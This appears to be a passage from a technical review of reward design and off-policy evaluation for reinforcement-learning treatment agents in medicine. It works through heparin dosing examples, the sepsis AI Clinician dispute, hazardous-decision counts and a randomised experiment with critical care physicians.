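Knox and colleagues also measure how much risk a reward accepts. The designer picks a certain outcome B, a worse outcome A and a better outcome C, then finds the probability p at which

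G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A),

where G is the total reward for an outcome. For a car, B is staying parked, C is arriving safely and A is crashing, so 1 − p is the highest crash risk at which the reward still favours setting off. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

For the heparin penalty, B is a major bleed, A is a stroke and C is no harm. If a bleed has a weight of 1 and a stroke a weight of 3, the equation becomes −1 = (1 − p) × (−3), so 1 − p, the chance of a stroke, is one third. The penalty therefore treats a major bleed that is sure to happen as being as bad as a one-in-three chance of a stroke. A doctor or patient can disagree with that comparison without knowing about reinforcement learning. The designer should also ask about risks of a realistic size, such as whether preventing one stroke per 100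 patients is worth three extra major bleeds, because people may answer the two questions differently.

Readers can run these checks on a published reward only if they know the discount factor, the length of a time step and the rule for ending an episode. Only one of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely reported all three along with the reward.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that some of the eight checks, such as whether a reward encourages unwanted behaviour, are impractical to do by hand in a complex task. The objection applies to medicine too, because doctors could compare only a few dozen of the enormous number of possible pairs of treatment courses. One clear failure is enough to reject a penalty, but a penalty that passes every comparison may still have faults nobody thought to look for.

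### Finding where the recommendation changes

People will rarely agree on how to weigh organ failure, bleeding and stroke against each other, so the designer needs to know how much the weights can vary before the recommended dose changes. For the example patient, the range of stroke weights that favours each dose depends on the weight on bleeding. The table shows these ranges with the weight on organ failure fixed at 1.

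| Weight on bleeding | Stroke weights that favour no heparin | Reduced dose | Full dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | below 1.0 | above 1.0 |
| 1 | below 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.67 | above 2.67 |
| 2 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 6.0 | above 6.0 |

A stroke weight of 3 leads to the full dose when the bleed weight is 1, but to the reduced dose when the bleed weight is 2. A tester who varies only one weight at a time would miss this.

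The switch points don't show how much a wrong weight matters. Suppose the designer uses a stroke weight of 2 and the patient's own weight is 3, with bleeding at 1. The agent chooses the reduced dose, although the full dose is slightly better at the patient's weight. The loss is equivalent to 5 bleeds per 1,000 patients. If the patient's weight is 6, the loss rises to 50.

Zhao argues that when small changes in a reward produce qualitatively different policies, the results reveal a specification problem rather than a best policy. That is too strict when two doses are nearly tied and either would do. A designer who reports the loss as well as the switch point can tell a harmless change of dose from a dangerous one.

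The switch points also depend on the estimated risks. If the full dose caused bleeding in 8% of patients instead of 10%, the agent would switch to it at a stroke weight of 1.33, half the original figure. An error of two percentage points in one risk can matter as much as a serious disagreement about values, so the designer should vary both the risks and the weights.

### Changing the reward on the same records

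An agent that makes a sequence of decisions has no simple table of risks, so researchers have to retrain it with each new reward. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) did this for sepsis in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using data from 7,956 MIMIC-III patients. Their baseline agent chose fluids and vasopressors every hour, and its reward was the hourly improvement in the patient's estimated odds of surviving 30 days. The alternative reward combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant C set the balance between them.

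Agents trained on the long-term reward recommended high fluid doses more often than the baseline agent at every value of C that Lu and colleagues tried. At C = 100, the agent recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time. The policies also varied considerably with C. The researchers trained each agent five times and used different criteria to pick the best run for the two kinds of reward, which could explain part of the gap between short-term and long-term rewards.

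In those repeated runs, different random starting values led to clearly different policies with similar estimated values, even though the data and reward were the same. The variation was greater for the long-term reward. A designer who changes a weight and sees a new recommendation therefore can't tell from one run whether the weight caused it. The designer needs several runs for each weight, and can attribute a change to the weight only if it exceeds the normal variation between runs.

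Other technical choices had effects just as large. When Lu and colleagues left past treatment out of the patient's description, the agent recommended a vasopressor at every step. Without a record of earlier doses, it could not learn that the harm from too much of a drug accumulates. No change to the penalty weights would have corrected this. Lu and colleagues suggest looking for situations in which agents trained under many reasonable settings make the same recommendation, and having doctors and epidemiologists examine only those recommendations.

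*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) compared two sepsis agents trained on 20,496 intensive-care stays. One was rewarded only for survival at 90 days. The other also lost points whenever mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg. For patients with low blood pressure, the second agent used less fluid and chose aggressive vasopressor doses more often.

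The lower 95% bound on the estimated value was 88.64 for the agent with the pressure penalty and 86.01 for the agent trained on survival alone, each measured with its own reward. Drudi and colleagues conclude that the pressure penalty helped the agent learn a better policy. This is possible because a reward at every step is easier to learn from. But an agent trained perfectly on survival alone would have the best possible survival score, and a pressure penalty can only lower a policy's total. The result therefore means that the survival agent was poorly trained, that the estimates were noisy, or both. The comparison also does not show whether the extra vasopressors caused harm, because neither reward has a term for bleeding or stroke.

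### How off-policy evaluation works

Figures like these come from off-policy evaluation, usually by *importance sampling*. The method takes past patients and gives each one a weight:

weight = (new policy's probability of choosing the recorded dose) / (doctors' probability of choosing it)

For a course of treatment with several decisions, the patient's weight is the product of the weights for each step. The estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns. *Weighted* importance sampling, the version most sepsis studies use, calculates this average by dividing the sum of weight × return by the sum of the weights.

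Suppose 2,000 past patients resembled the example patient, and doctors gave 1,800 of them the reduced dose and 200 the full dose, with no pattern in who got which. A new policy always gives the full dose. Patients on the reduced dose get a weight of 0/0.9 = 0, and those on the full dose get 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is the average result of the 200 patients on the full dose. If doctors had given the full dose to half the patients with an earlier clot and a tenth of the others, the full-dose patients in these groups would get weights of 2 and 10 respectively, which restores the original mix of patients.

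Suppose that the designer left bleeding out of the penalty and that the patients' results match the example table exactly. The policy's estimated penalty is 0.27 + 0.02 = 0.290 and the doctors' is 0.3125, so the policy appears better. With all three harms included at equal weights, the policy's penalty is 0.390 and the doctors' is 0.3675, so the policy is worse. Importance sampling was accurate in both cases, but evaluating the policy with its training penalty cannot reveal that the penalty is wrong, and more records would only make the misleading estimate more precise.

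### Reporting each harm separately

We can use the same weights to estimate each harm separately. The table lists these estimates for the 2,000 patients, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Harm | Reduced dose (1,800 patients) | Full dose (200 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 28% (26 to 30) | 27% (21 to 34) |
| Major bleeding | 5% (4 to 6) | 10% (6 to 15) |
| Stroke | 3.5% (2.7 to 4.5) | 2% (0.5 to 5) |

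A doctor can see from the table that the full dose probably causes more bleeding, and that its benefit for stroke is uncertain because the 2% figure is based on four strokes.

The example understates the difficulty because it has only one decision. A sepsis agent that acts every four hours makes 18 decisions in three days. If doctors have a 50% chance of choosing its recommended dose at each step, only one course in 262,144 will match it throughout, and a database of 20,000 patients would probably contain none. If they agree 90% of the time, about 15% of courses will match, but a policy that close to current practice offers less to gain.

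Confounding can reverse the separate estimates. Suppose doctors reserved the full dose for patients with twice the usual risk of stroke and half the usual risk of bleeding. About 4% of those patients would have strokes and about 5% would have bleeds. Compared with the reduced dose, the full dose would appear to cause strokes and have no effect on bleeding, although it actually prevents strokes and causes bleeding. Importance sampling corrects for this only if the records contain the doctors' reasons for choosing each dose and the estimate of their choices uses those reasons.

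Averages can also hide differences between patients, as Murphy and Saenz found when they reported high-risk cases separately. The choice of groups affects which differences readers can see. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues tested a system that uses similar past patients to estimate the risk of death under each of twelve treatments, then recommends the one with the lowest estimated risk. The system isn't a reinforcement learning agent, but they evaluated it with the same method, on 6,928 patients from MIMIC-IV.

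Overall, the recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors' treatment (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). For patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, they scored 2.98 points lower (6.24 lower to 1.38 higher). This interval includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the recommendations were harmful, but they did significantly worse for these patients than for the rest. Dividing patients by SOFA score, an obvious way to identify the sickest, showed no such difference. The score used to compare treatments combined discharge outcomes with changes in illness severity, so the results don't show which harm became more common.

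### Bad policies as a test of the evaluation

Designers can test an evaluation method by using it to score policies that no doctor would follow. Luo uses several, including random doses, no drugs for anyone and the maximum dose for everyone. If one of these scores higher than doctors do, the evaluation is probably at fault. Luo found that reinforcement learning algorithms sometimes scored lower than such simple policies.

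This problem was at the centre of a dispute about the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues) reported that the AI Clinician's treatments had a reliably higher average value than those of doctors, and that mortality was lowest when doctors' doses matched its recommendations. *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) pointed out that, in the first paper's own results, giving no drugs to anyone also scored higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 versions of the model.

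Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling. When doctors do everything right for a very sick patient who dies anyway, the death counts against them. But it barely affects the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently, because importance sampling gives that case little or no weight when scoring the policy.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-drug estimate drops every patient who received a drug and so covers only the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician's estimate was not inflated in the same way, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave on average. That is good evidence that it had not simply learned to leave patients untreated. But its estimate still came mostly from patients whose doctors agreed with it, and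 the reply does not show that those patients were typical. In 237 of the model's 750 patient states, 5% or fewer of the doctors' decisions matched the model's recommendation.

### Inspecting individual recommendations

Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version of the agent and examined its recommendations for one patient. The patient's mean arterial pressure was below the usual target of 65 mmHg for much of a 15-hour period, and the agent recommended no treatment.

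Komorowski and colleagues called the case cherry-picked. Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The patient's own doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in the vasopressor dose, which suggests unusual circumstances. These are fair objections to judging the AI Clinician by one patient, but a designer can still use a single strange recommendation to decide where to look for problems.

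To follow up such a case, Knox and colleagues suggest taking the course with the suspicious behaviour, changing only that behaviour and comparing the total rewards. Here, the survival reward is +100 whether or not the low pressure was treated, as long as the patient lives. The designer then has to decide whether giving the same reward in both cases is acceptable. Komorowski and colleagues defend it because trials have found that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. Jeter and colleagues consider it a fault because the agent never learns directly how the drugs affect blood pressure.

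### Counting hazardous decisions

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues, including several of the AI Clinician's designers, used expert advice and published evidence to define four hazardous decisions. They counted these across 984,269 treatment decisions from MIMIC-III rather than examining a single patient. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, a rough sign of how much blood is returning to the heart (both in mmHg).

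| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the hazardous decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 54% |
| B | MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| C | MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
| D | MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 37% |

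Scenario B covers all three harms, since Festor and colleagues list organ failure, bleeding and stroke as dangers of excessive blood pressure. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in C was not significant. These results are better evidence about untreated low blood pressure than Jeter and colleagues' single patient.

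Festor and colleagues then retrained the agent with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision. The retrained agent made 18,929 hazardous decisions, compared with 21,489 for the doctors and 20,079 for the original agent. That is 12% fewer than the doctors but only about 6% fewer than the original agent. A ban would have removed all of these decisions, including justified ones, such as deliberately raising blood pressure after a bleed around the brain.

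The researchers chose a 30-point penalty by trial and error because it was large enough to change the policy. Knox and colleagues warn against this practice, which they found in all eight driving teams that described their methods. A penalty tuned to one algorithm and one dataset may behave differently with others, and its size no longer reflects how bad the harm is. If the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death still applied, 30 points would equal 15 percentage points of mortality. Seven hazardous decisions would add up to a 210-point penalty, more than the 200-point difference between survival and death. The researchers would have found both figures before training if they had used the exchange-rate test.

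The estimated value fell from 99.5 for the original agent to 90 for the retrained one. Festor and colleagues point out that the value depends on the reward, so adding penalties was bound to lower it. Scoring both agents on survival alone would have shown whether the safer policy reduced estimated survival. The figures are also hard to believe as estimates of survival. If survival scores +100, death scores −100 and there is no discounting, a value of 99.5 means a mortality of 0.25%, and the doctors' value of 0 means 50%. Komorowski and colleagues reported an actual mortality of 22.5% in their data, which corresponds to a value of 55.

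The hazard count's main strength is that it doesn't depend on these estimates, but it measures decisions rather than outcomes. Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients did worse after the decisions they called hazardous, and doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were less ill.

### From old records to the bedside

Zhao arranges the evidence for a treatment policy as a ladder of six steps, each of which raises a different question about the penalty.

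| Step | Question about the penalty |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Who chose the harms and weights, and which safety rules must never be broken? |
| Identification | Can the records support a fair comparison for each harm? |
| Estimation | Do different evaluation methods agree, and how uncertain are they? |
| Stress testing | Does the policy remain acceptable with other weights, outcome definitions and patient groups? |
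| Prospective evaluation | Do patients benefit when doctors use the recommendations? |
| Monitoring | Does the benefit last as patients and practice change? |

Zhao also wants every study to list each part of its reward with its scale and timing, say who helped choose it, and repeat the analysis with different weights or time horizons. A study that uses a proxy should cite evidence that improving the proxy helps patients. When a trade-off is disputed, Zhao considers a Pareto frontier or reporting each outcome separately more informative than one weighted return. Under these rules, designers of the sepsis agents that share the constants −0.025, −0.125 and −2 would have to explain why each value is right for patients.

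Most published work stops well before the fifth step. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* concludes that most evidence on AI for fluid treatment is still retrospective and suitable mainly for generating hypotheses.

Sivaraman and colleagues took a step towards prospective evidence with a randomised experiment. Between October and December 2025, 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. The physicians saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Each also decided one case without advice.

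| Advice | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice had a statistically significant effect compared with no advice, although giving a single recommendation did significantly better than giving options to avoid. When the single recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a better dose close to it. A policy's quality alone is therefore a weak guide to what will happen when physicians use it.

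When the system offered options to consider, some physicians found it frustrating to see conflicting options with similar predicted results. Methods that return several treatments and leave the choice to the doctor could have the same problem. However, the system had ranked the options by predicted mortality alone. A list that showed each option's risks of bleeding and stroke might work better, but the experiment did not test one.

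The experts' ratings also combined all harms into one judgement, and no patients were treated, so the experiment could not show whether any harm became more or less common. A clinical trial that counted each harm separately could show this, but it would have to be large. If the true stroke risks were 3.5% on the reduced dose and 2% on the full dose, a trial would need about 1,900 patients on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than ten times as many as the RATE heparin trial enrolled.
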